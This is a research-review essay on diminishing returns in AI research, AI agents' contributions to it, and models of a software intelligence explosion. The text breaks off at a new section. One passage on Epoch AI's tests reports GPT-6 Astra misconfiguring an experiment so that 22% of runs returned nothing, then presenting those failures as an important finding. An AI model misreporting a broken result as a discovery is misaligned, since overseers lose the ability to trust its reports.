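Before these estimates existed for language models, some people looked for depletion in the scientific literature. If the burden of knowledge is growing in AI, papers should have more authors and references over time. In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) checked both in AI papers from 1983 to 2023. The sample contained 5,186 papers from twelve long-standing journals and conferences, and 1,422 preprints with more than 15 citations.

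The average numbers of authors and references both rose, and they rose faster among the preprints. Brendel and Schweitzer found similar trends in leading mathematics and economics journals, and also looked at how old researchers were when they first published there. Harrison did not do this for AI because it would have required finding the authors' dates of birth by hand. The study therefore provides no evidence that AI researchers are making their discoveries later in life.

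The sample is also unrepresentative of the field. Harrison wanted venues with many papers from before 2000, which excluded newer venues and also NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference founded in 1987, because the database held only 48 of its papers from the early years. Unlike Brendel and Schweitzer, Harrison did not restrict the sample to researchers' first publications. An increase in papers by established scientists, who may have more collaborators, could therefore explain some of the trend. Harrison thought there was about an 80% chance that the trend would survive this restriction.

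Aaron Scher, commenting on the study, proposed a simpler explanation. Graduate students now have to publish more papers, and joining other people's projects is an easy way to do it. Norms for how many references a paper needs may also have changed. Harrison conceded that the original wording had been too strong and called the results a weak addition to other evidence. Some of that evidence comes from patents, where teams have also grown but academic norms can't be the reason. Harrison's data also end in 2023, so they are of little use for judging how fast AI ideas are running out today.

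## What AI agents add when they search for improvements

Estimates of r treat research effort as the same whoever supplies it. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, don't fit this assumption well. They search quickly and cheaply, but most of what they have found in AI research so far has been fairly easy to find. Cunningham and Shetty, researchers at METR, designed their apple-picking model for this kind of searcher.

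In the model, possible improvements to an algorithm hang on a tree at different heights. People can reach all of them, given enough time. Agents can reach only a share q, on the lower branches, but find those faster for the same money. Neither knows where the remaining apples are, so finds get rarer as the tree empties. The share of improvements still on the tree is

remaining = q e^(−h x_H − a x_A) + (1 − q) e^(−h x_H)

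where x_H and x_A are spending on people and on agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds improvements. (Cunningham and Shetty use other letters, which would clash with those in Jones's formula.) The part with q describes the low branches, where both search, and the part with 1 − q describes the high branches, where only people can.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them five times as fast as people do, so q = 0.4, a = 5 and h = 1. These numbers are invented for illustration. The table shows how much remains to be found at different levels of spending.

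| Total spending | Agents only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 90% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 82% | 75% |
| 0.44 | 64% | 64% | 59% |
| 1 | 60% | 37% | 34% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% | 12% |

Agents lead until spending reaches about 0.44, when people overtake them. However much money goes to agents, they never get below 60%.

The best plan spends about 0.2 on agents and the rest on people. By the time it switches, agents have found five-eighths of the improvements they can reach, and only a fifth of all remaining improvements are within their reach. Since agents are five times as fast, the next dollar then buys as much from a person as from an agent. In general, the plan switches when spending on agents reaches x_A = (1/a) ln[q(a − h)/((1 − q)h)], and starting with agents makes sense only if qa > h.

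### A jump instead of a lasting speed-up

Suppose one unit of spending is a year of the field's budget. In the example, agents bring the tree down to 75% for 0.196 of a year's budget, while people would have needed 0.288, so the field ends up about five weeks ahead of where it would have been. When people take over again, each month of their work removes the same percentage of what is left as it would have without the agents, so the field stays five weeks ahead.

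Even if the agents cost nothing to run and found every improvement within their reach, the lead would be only about six months. Cheaper agents bring the field closer to that limit, but only a longer reach can raise it. A stronger model with a longer reach brings a new batch of improvements, and with it another jump.

Cunningham and Shetty expect better AI to produce jumps in progress, whereas most models of AI-assisted research predict a permanently higher rate of progress. In some of these models, AI makes every researcher more productive. In others, AI systems can already do everything researchers do, and better algorithms let a company run more of them. Cunningham and Shetty think overall progress will probably still look smooth, because companies release models often and keep improving the software that runs them.

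We can combine the apple-picking model with Jones's formula by measuring progress as the human effort it would have taken. People add to this total for as long as they work, but an agent of a given strength can add only a fixed amount, at most about half a year of effort in the example. If the field has already had ten years of effort and r is 1, another half year raises efficiency by about 5%.

For the same reason, two agent runs are worth less than two weeks of human work. Suppose one run costs 0.196 in the example and finds as much as a person does in a week. A second run starts on a tree with fewer low apples and adds less than half a week's worth, and a third adds about a fifth. No number of runs matches two weeks of human work, because the total can't exceed about 1.8 weeks' worth.

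Cunningham and Shetty suggest rating an agent by the amount of human work at which equal spending on the agent and on people brings equal progress. Their rough estimates for March 2026 range from about a week of professional work in one place to about a month in another. The rating also depends on the starting point. An agent should do well on an algorithm that only people have worked on, but much worse if similar agents have already improved it.

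### What agents have found

Agents can improve on expert work. Google's AlphaEvolve uses the language model Gemini to write many variants of a program, test them and build on the best ones. Cunningham and Shetty cite two of its results from 2025: a 23% speed-up of an important routine in Gemini's training, and a better rule for scheduling computing jobs that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. Another system, TTT-Discover, beat the best human version of a routine used in AlphaFold by more than 15%. The engineers who set that task thought TTT-Discover's strategy resembled that of the best human entries, "but executed better".

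In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, from March 2026, an agent repeatedly changed the code for training a small language model, trained the model for about five minutes on one chip, and kept the change if the result was better. Over about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, the kept changes cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, or roughly 0.6% each.

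Karpathy had not found these changes by hand. He says they were real improvements but doesn't consider them groundbreaking research. Many adjusted the optimizer's constants. Some just changed the random seed, the number that sets the model's random starting state, and a gain from that is probably luck. Karpathy also found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

The nanoGPT speedrun allows a comparison between agents and people, because contestants publish every record. Between May 2024 and early 2026, 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Contestants credited AI systems with helping on four of the recent records.

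| Improvement | Source | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Two known changes to model design, bundled together | People, from other projects | 32% |
| FlexAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer | People, from another project | 30% |
| Muon, a new optimizer | People, original research | 21% |
| Connections that skip from early to late layers | People, adapting a 2015 idea from computer vision | 8% |
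| Fast library calls in place of slow loops | AI system | about 1.2% |
| Two chip operations merged into one | AI system | about 0.9% |

Muon is the best example of a deep find. It evens out each update to the model so that a few directions don't dominate the learning. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. The two AI contributions, by contrast, are standard programming tricks that would speed up many programs. At METR's rough price of $2,500 in human labour for each 1% improvement, they are worth about $3,000 and $2,250.

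The contrast between 21% and 1% is somewhat unfair to the agents. Muon appeared in October 2024, when a run still took half an hour and many improvements had yet to be found. The AI contributions came after dozens of other records, when everyone was probably finding less. The average record cut the time by about 4.4%. A fairer test would compare the AI contributions with human ones from the same months.

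The size of a gain is also a poor measure of its depth. In AlgoTune, a test of how well language models speed up numerical programs, a model achieved one of the largest gains, a 142-fold speedup, by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard linear algebra library, which most engineers would know to do. Two of the biggest speedrun gains by people also came from borrowing known techniques. The better reason to call the AI contributions shallow is that none involved a new idea about how models learn.

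The mathematician Terence Tao has described something similar in work on the open problems Paul Erdős left. AI had helped to solve about fifty of them, and about six hundred remained. Tao compared the systems to machines that can jump two metres and clear the lowest walls in a mountain range, but are bad at making partial progress on the higher ones. He expected the next big advance in models to clear a few more. OpenAI's mathematics release in October 2026, with its 372 results, looks like a much larger jump of this kind.

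### Agents inside the laboratories

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had finished, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the increase can't be attributed to ability alone. The estimated success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

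An agent can finish a task without finding an improvement. For example, an agent that watches a training run overnight only gives a researcher more time to think. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. People at OpenAI still decided where to search, while agents did a growing share of the searching.

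OpenAI's spending on agents is harder to reconcile with the apple-picking model, in which spending more on the same agent soon stops being worthwhile. At list prices, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI may have kept increasing its use because newer agents could find improvements that older ones couldn't, or because they saved researchers time in ways not included in the model. Part of the increase may also come from switching to more expensive AI models.

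The clearest sign that agents can now find harder ideas comes from OpenAI's interviews with researchers, summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra. Cunningham and Shetty had pictured pre-training as a tree with most of its apples near the top, because pre-training ideas are so expensive to test at scale. If agents now contribute to pre-training, they have extended their reach in one of the harder areas. But the same researchers complained about the agents' judgement, and "helped generate" could mean anything from supplying a central idea to making a useful plot.

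Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, including planning research projects and analysing data. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI sets for employees. The models proposed promising research directions but were worse at turning them into experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of answers that 22% of runs returned nothing, and presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

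That kind of mistake matters a lot for deep finds, because an agent that can't tell a broken experiment from a real result will discard good ideas and keep bad ones, however many it tries. A new round in November tested six models, and none met the employee standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

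Relying on first attempts seems like the opposite of what the agent did in autoresearch, where it made 700 attempts. The difference may be that Karpathy's program scored each change automatically and sent the agent back to try again. A research plan has no such score, so the agent has to judge for itself whether its first attempt is good enough. This would also explain why Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

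### Whether "shallow" is still the right word

An AI model has also found a faster Fourier transform, which people had missed for sixty years. It's hard to call that a shallow find. But it doesn't contradict the apple-picking model, because that model defines a low apple as one that agents can reach. By that definition, no discovery, however impressive, could count against the model. The model's testable claim is that returns fall quickly when people run the same agent again on the same problem, and recover when they run a stronger one.

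The Fourier result does count against a common reading of the model, in which agents and people agree about which apples are high. In the basic model people can reach every apple, but some may take them so long that in practice only agents find them. Agents may also struggle with things people find easy, such as noticing that an experiment is broken, so a single height can't describe how hard an apple is to reach for both agents and people.

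It is less clear what a discovery in mathematics implies about what agents can discover in AI research. A computer can check a proof step by step, so an agent can try many strange ideas and learn with little compute which ones work. To test a new training method, an agent may have to wait for a large and expensive run. Testing the kernels that AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover improved is more like checking a proof, since timing a routine takes very little compute. What agents can discover may therefore depend as much on how easily they can check an idea as on how deep it is.

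The calculation of the jumps changes considerably when the agents' reach is rising. The table uses the earlier example and assumes that agents cost nothing and find everything they can reach.

| Share of improvements within agents' reach | Total lead over people working alone |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 months |
| 60% | 11 months |
| 80% | 19 months |
| 90% | 28 months |
| 99% | 55 months |

Raising the agents' reach from 40% to 60% adds five months, while raising it from 60% to 80% adds eight. People find the last few improvements very slowly, so agents that can find them save a lot of human work. If reach rises steadily, each jump is larger than the one before, and frequent jumps would be hard to distinguish from a lasting speed-up.

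This makes current measurements difficult to interpret. METR estimated that on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress about twice as fast as before. Either a lasting speed-up or a quick series of jumps could produce this figure. A company could distinguish them by having some teams use the same agent for a year while others get each new one. If the apple-picking model is right, the teams that keep the same agent should slow back down towards the old human rate.

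### When agents extend their own reach

So far, the agents' reach has been set outside the model. But in AI research, the improvements that agents find can be used to build the next agents. Cunningham and Shetty add this feedback by assuming that each generation of agents finds every improvement within its reach, and that the next generation's reach depends on how much people and agents have already found.

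Once enough improvements have accumulated to build a useful agent, each further one raises the next generation's reach by a fixed amount, k. Let f be the density of improvements at the height the agents have just reached. Without further human work, progress sustains itself if

k f > 1

This means each extension of reach uncovers enough improvements to produce a larger extension. Cunningham and Shetty also state the condition in terms of time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model succeeds at it in 50% of attempts. Doubling the agents' time horizon has to make them good enough at research to more than double the next generation's time horizon. METR has found that time horizons double every few months, but this doesn't show that the condition holds, because people and growing compute have also contributed to those doublings.

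The equations imply that the condition is harder to meet if people have already searched the same branches. If people have found half of the improvements just above the agents' reach, only half remain to help the next generation, so k f has to exceed 2.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that k f is 1.5 and a new generation of agents has just extended its reach from 40% to 44%. On a tree that people have not touched, the next extensions are 6, 9 and 13.5 percentage points, and agents pass human reach in the fifth generation from now. If people have already picked half of everything above the agents' reach, the extensions shrink to 3, then 2.25, then about 1.7 points, and reach never exceeds 56%. The two cases differ only in how much people had already picked.

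Self-improvement therefore depends on how many finds lie just above the agents' current reach, not on how many remain overall. A bare stretch in the middle of the tree could stop the agents even if the top were full of excellent ideas. People could get them past it, because human finds also raise the next generation's reach. Nobody has measured how closely spaced the finds in AI research are. The speedrun comes closest to a public log of easy and hard finds, but it covers one small model, and someone would still have to judge how hard the find behind each of its 77 records was.

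### What the model leaves out

The tree in the apple-picking model never grows new apples. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that in reality, human discoveries make room for more discoveries by agents. For example, a new optimizer like Muon has settings that nobody has tuned yet, and tuning is the kind of work the agent did well in autoresearch.

This omission affects the model's main conclusion. Suppose a team needs three months to find a deep improvement and a fourth to tune everything around it. If agents take over the tuning with almost no effort from the team, the team can start on the next deep improvement a month earlier each time. It then finds a third more deep improvements a year for as long as this pattern holds. This lasting but limited speed-up doesn't require the agents to have any deep ideas.

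The model also leaves out the help that agents give to people, such as fixing a researcher's broken code. OpenAI's account suggests this help is substantial. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Cunningham and Shetty expect that in the long run agents will matter more for replacing people than for helping them, but don't know which effect is larger now.

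The model also makes the simplifying assumption that past finds don't help anyone decide where to look next. People can focus on promising branches, and Cunningham and Shetty are unsure how much this would change their results. If people are better than agents at choosing branches, the advantage of cheap agents is smaller than their speed suggests. Having people choose the branches and agents search them might then work better than the model's plan of using agents first and people afterwards.

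Finally, the model counts only the cost of searching, while much AI research also needs scarce compute for experiments. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, interprets OpenAI's November charts as showing that researchers' use of agents had risen by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This may be because agents produce ideas and code faster than OpenAI can find chips to test them. Researchers may also be running fewer but better experiments, or using agents for work that doesn't need experiments.

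## Whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns

AI researchers run on chips, so making AI more efficient lets the same chips run more of them. If a company has enough chips to run a million AI researchers, halving the computation each one needs lets it run two million. If AI did all the research, progress would therefore increase research effort, which would bring more progress. A *software intelligence explosion* is the case where this feedback is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating through better software alone.

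### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that the number of AI researchers is proportional to algorithmic efficiency. Then R = cA, where c is a constant, and Jones's formula becomes

dA/dt = δ c^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ c^λ A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while depletion divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r equals 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential.

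Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table applies this to three of the published estimates of r, assuming no duplication (λ = 1) and a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | Source | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Erdil and colleagues, chess | 15% longer | about 10 years |
| 1 | The threshold | the same | 5 years |
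| 1.07 | Tadepalli | 4% shorter | about 4 years |
| 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill, language models | 28% shorter | under 2 years |

Duplication makes these changes smaller. With the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues found for chess, each doubling would take only about 6% longer than the last.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026) calculated how quickly progress might accelerate. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results from three subfields of AI, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current doubling time for training efficiency, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

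However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at 1 or below. With λ = 1 and the same r of about 1.39, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, but the estimate also assumes that nothing else limits the research.

### The jump at the start

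The threshold concerns what happens after AI has taken over the research. Automating the research could also cause a large jump in effort, which Forethought treats separately from any later acceleration.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the new workforce from the amount of text that AI systems can produce. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and models working on AI research tasks for up to eight hours produce about 500,000 tokens on average. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low end of 2 million would be roughly a thousandfold increase.

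If experiments did not limit progress, a thousandfold increase in effort would make progress about 15 times as fast, using the λ from chess. With r at 0.83, progress would then slow, but it would return to its original pace only after efficiency had doubled about 49 times. That is an improvement of several hundred trillion-fold, so software would very likely reach its limits first. An r somewhat below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration but still allows a long period of much faster progress.

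The jump could be much smaller if millions of AI researchers duplicate each other's work more than thousands of people do. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that loss and repetition will grow as developers add agents and compute, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Copies of one model probably have more similar ideas than the same number of people would. If so, λ would fall as the workforce grew, and estimates from human research would overstate r. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested these formulas on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question.

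### The time it takes to build the next model

The formula also assumes that every improvement helps the researchers immediately, but a company has to train and deploy a better model before that model can do any research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

In the formula, an r of 1.89 implies that efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 28% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take less than 22 months. Ord shows that efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time if there is a minimum generation time, however much each generation improves on the last. Only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each makes only a finite gain. Generation times would have to shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely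 many generations to fit.

The minimum generation time could also limit accelerations less extreme than a rise to infinite efficiency. In the same example, the fourth doubling should take about 2.3 months, but Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. Companies could get around this by improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training faster. Ord thinks each of these loops would eventually reach its own minimum time.

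Ord considers it plausible that each generation of AI improves on the last by a constant factor. The growth rate would then rise as generations got shorter, stay high and steady once they could get no shorter, and fall as AI approached some ceiling. Progress in the middle stage could be much faster than today's, even though the growth rate would no longer be rising.

### More AI labour and more tasks for it to do

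AI does not yet do all the research, so Tadepalli models the stage when it can do only some of the many tasks involved. Progress depends on all of these tasks. *Capability* is the share of them that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work a given amount of compute can do on them. An improvement at a task AI could already do counts as a gain in efficiency.

Improving efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because people still have to do the rest of the work. Economists call this a Baumol effect: the task that improves most slowly ends up holding back the whole. The ceiling on research effort, compared with what the same people could do without AI, is

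(share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. No one has estimated σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from a model of the wider economy. With that value, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort about 6-fold if AI could do half of the tasks and about 370-fold if it could do 90% of them.

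Improving capability alone fails for a different reason. AI could take on more tasks, but the same chips would have to cover all of them, leaving fewer AI workers for each. Total effort could never exceed the combined effort of the people and this fixed AI workforce, and the growth rate would slowly fall as ideas were depleted. A software explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress.

To state this precisely, let A be the general level of AI technology. Suppose that efficiency rises as A^η while the share of tasks only people can do falls as A^−μ. The two conditions are

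λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency return plays the same role as r did under full automation. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling on research effort doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from time horizons. The model assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. As the time horizon grows, AI can automate more work, and how much more depends on how working hours are spread across short and long tasks.

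Tadepalli used the lengths of 96 software and research tasks, which METR measured by timing skilled people. For T above four hours, the share of working time spent on tasks longer than T falls roughly as 1/T^1.31. Each doubling of AI's time horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining work. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and 46% of that growth seems to come from better software rather than more training compute. The software improvements alone should shrink the share of work that only people can do by more than two-thirds a year.

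These steps give a capability return of 3.45, but the evidence is limited. Only 15 of the tasks take longer than four hours, and none takes longer than 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability return falls to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested.

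Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. Chan and colleagues report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The remaining share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a rate of about 0.70 log points a year. Crediting 46% of that decline to software, as before, and using Tadepalli's other inputs gives a capability return of about 0.96, just below the threshold. These figures cover only one company over five months, and the change may speed up as AI takes on harder work. But the result suggests that capability is a less certain part of the case for an explosion than the estimate of 3.45 implies.

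### What the simulation found

Tadepalli drew values for all six inputs 200,000 times from ranges meant to cover the published evidence.

| | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45–2.52 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Share of draws above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the return for capability was above 1 in 37%, only the return for efficiency was in 7%, and neither was in the remaining 7%.

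The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs and on a model that leaves out experiments, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli writes that data this noisy can't support a precise probability even if the model is right.

The comparison between the two returns is more robust, since the return to efficiency was lower in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty about the outcome. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

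A government that wanted to prevent an explosion would also have reason to watch efficiency. In the model, lowering the efficiency return to about 6% below its central estimate would be enough, however fast capability grew. But the true return is uncertain, so the government couldn't tell whether it needed to cut it by 6%, by half or not at all.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Tadepalli's model includes AI and human labour but not experiments. If the number of researchers multiplies but the supply of chips for testing their ideas doesn't, ideas may pile up untested.

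How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute in research. A researcher with few chips can design experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and drop weak ideas before testing them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that if wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2% more compute per worker.

Whitfill and Wu worked out when a software explosion is possible for each kind of elasticity, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers.

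| Elasticity | What it means | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Enough labour can make up for a lack of compute | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Labour helps without limit, but less and less | r times labour's share of research above 1 |
| Below 1 | Fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort | ideas get easier to find as AI improves (β below 0) |

The last condition contradicts depletion, and Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers. The middle condition is also hard to meet. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, labour's share is one-third and r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than any central estimate for AI.

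To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean labour can replace compute quite easily.

The second version of the estimate counts only near-frontier experiments, meaning those close to the size of the largest training runs, instead of all research compute. The largest runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The laboratories still spent a growing share on compute, which suggests that they could not replace these experiments with labour. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model does not allow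 negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year. They warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

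### Ways around the bottleneck

Chan, Davidson and colleagues list several ways AI researchers might get around a shortage of compute. They could get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, work on methods that need less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments at all. Better software could also let them run each experiment with less compute.

The last reply works only for some kinds of experiment. If AI becomes ten times as efficient, a laboratory can run ten times as many experiments on a model as good as last year's best. But its newest model will also have improved, so it can run no more experiments at the new frontier than it could at the old one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this in a note. Efficiency gains help to the extent that researchers can learn about the next model by studying models like the last one.

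Small experiments have a mixed record of predicting results at full scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and cite research on how to divide compute between model size and data. But that research also produced Kaplan's rule, which looked nearly right at small scale and wasted compute at large scale. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't help either. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many, but that number still doesn't grow with AI labour. For extrapolation to help, AI would have to keep getting better at it.

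With an elasticity below 1, compute would eventually limit how much AI labour could speed up research, but the speed-up could still be large if the elasticity were close to 1. Suppose compute starts with two-thirds of the weight in research and AI labour becomes unlimited. Research effort could then rise by at most 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, about fivefold with 0.8, and about 38-fold with 0.9.

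Data could also be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models can generate their own practice data where a computer can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. Computers can check much AI research this way too, but fields such as biology depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

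### Naam's case against an explosion

The writer Ramez Naam makes the most prominent recent argument against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. But he expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

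Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes the case against in four points: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, faster progress requires exponentially more compute and money, and nobody has yet seen progress accelerate. Smith also cites similar work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

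Automated research can outrun diminishing returns if AI labour grows fast enough to compensate for them. Diminishing returns are present whether r is above or below 1, so their presence alone doesn't show whether this will happen. Rising costs don't show it either. While people do most of the research, a company has to pay for more of them to keep up the pace. After full automation, better software would supply part of the extra effort on the same chips.

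Naam's point about short pieces of research is stronger, but it describes a stage that may pass. With 26% of tasks automated, as at Anthropic in August, Tadepalli's ceiling formula implies that even unlimited AI labour could only about double research effort. With 90% automated, the ceiling would be well over a hundred times higher. We should therefore expect weak feedback today whether or not an explosion comes later. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not reached the necessary threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

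METR's report on the faster pace at Anthropic is a reason to doubt Naam's fourth point, that progress hasn't accelerated. The report includes a guess that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. A doubling of the pace also doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself.

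In a broader reply that Smith quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is similar to mathematics, where AI went quickly from poor to excellent. In both, he says, a persistent searcher who can connect ideas from many fields will find many easy discoveries, and a computer can check the results. The comparison is weaker for ideas that a laboratory can check only with a large training run. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also accepts that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result.

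Some of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR (2026) observes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to better AI, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength. Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve itself, so the dispute is over how strong the feedback is and how strong it could become.

### Adding hardware to the loop

All these arguments hold the stock of chips fixed. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models AI research as one part of a network in which progress in each field helps research in others. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

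A network of research fields can explode even when none of them would alone. As a simplified example, suppose AI does all the research in both software and chip design, and that doubling either software efficiency or the computing power of the chips doubles the amount of AI labour. Jones's formula, applied to both fields with the same λ, then implies an explosion if their values of r add up to more than 1. If software had an r of 0.83, which is too low for an explosion on its own, hardware would need an r of more than 0.17. The transistor density figures in Bloom and colleagues' study imply an r of about 5, though density is only one aspect of computing power.

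The hardware loop is much slower, however. A company can use better software almost immediately, while better chips have to wait for factories and data centres that take years to build. More chips would also relieve the shortage of compute for experiments. If software research turns out to need those experiments, an explosion might still happen, but only as fast as the factories and data centres can be built.

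### How much room is left

No explosion could continue forever because, as Chan and colleagues note, AI will meet computational and physical limits that eventually bring r below 1. Ord lists several ceilings that progress might reach, some much lower than others. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. Progress might stop well before that, since the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible program on the same chips, and the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. A lack of training data, or some weakness in the system that started the process, could stop it even earlier.

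The room left for software improvement matters because efficiency must double many times before progress speeds up much. With λ = 1, efficiency has to rise about 130-fold for progress to become ten times as fast if r is 1.89, and by a factor of about two million billion if r is 1.07. If software has room for one more thousandfold improvement, progress would be about 26 times as fast at the end as at the start with an r of 1.89, but only about 57% faster with an r of 1.07. These figures assume that r stays constant until the limit, but it would probably start falling earlier.

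Room for a thousandfold improvement is plausible, given that the training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019. But past gains don't guarantee that much room remains. For a billion samples, the fast Fourier transform was already within a factor of about 5.5 of the best possible. With that little room, even if r were 1.89, the pace of progress would only slightly more than double before the ideas ran out.

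## What a lead in algorithms is worth in a race

Better AI speeds up AI research, which also affects what a developer gains by being ahead. We can see how by applying Jones's formula to two developers who search for ideas separately and learn nothing from each other.

### Two developers on the same formula

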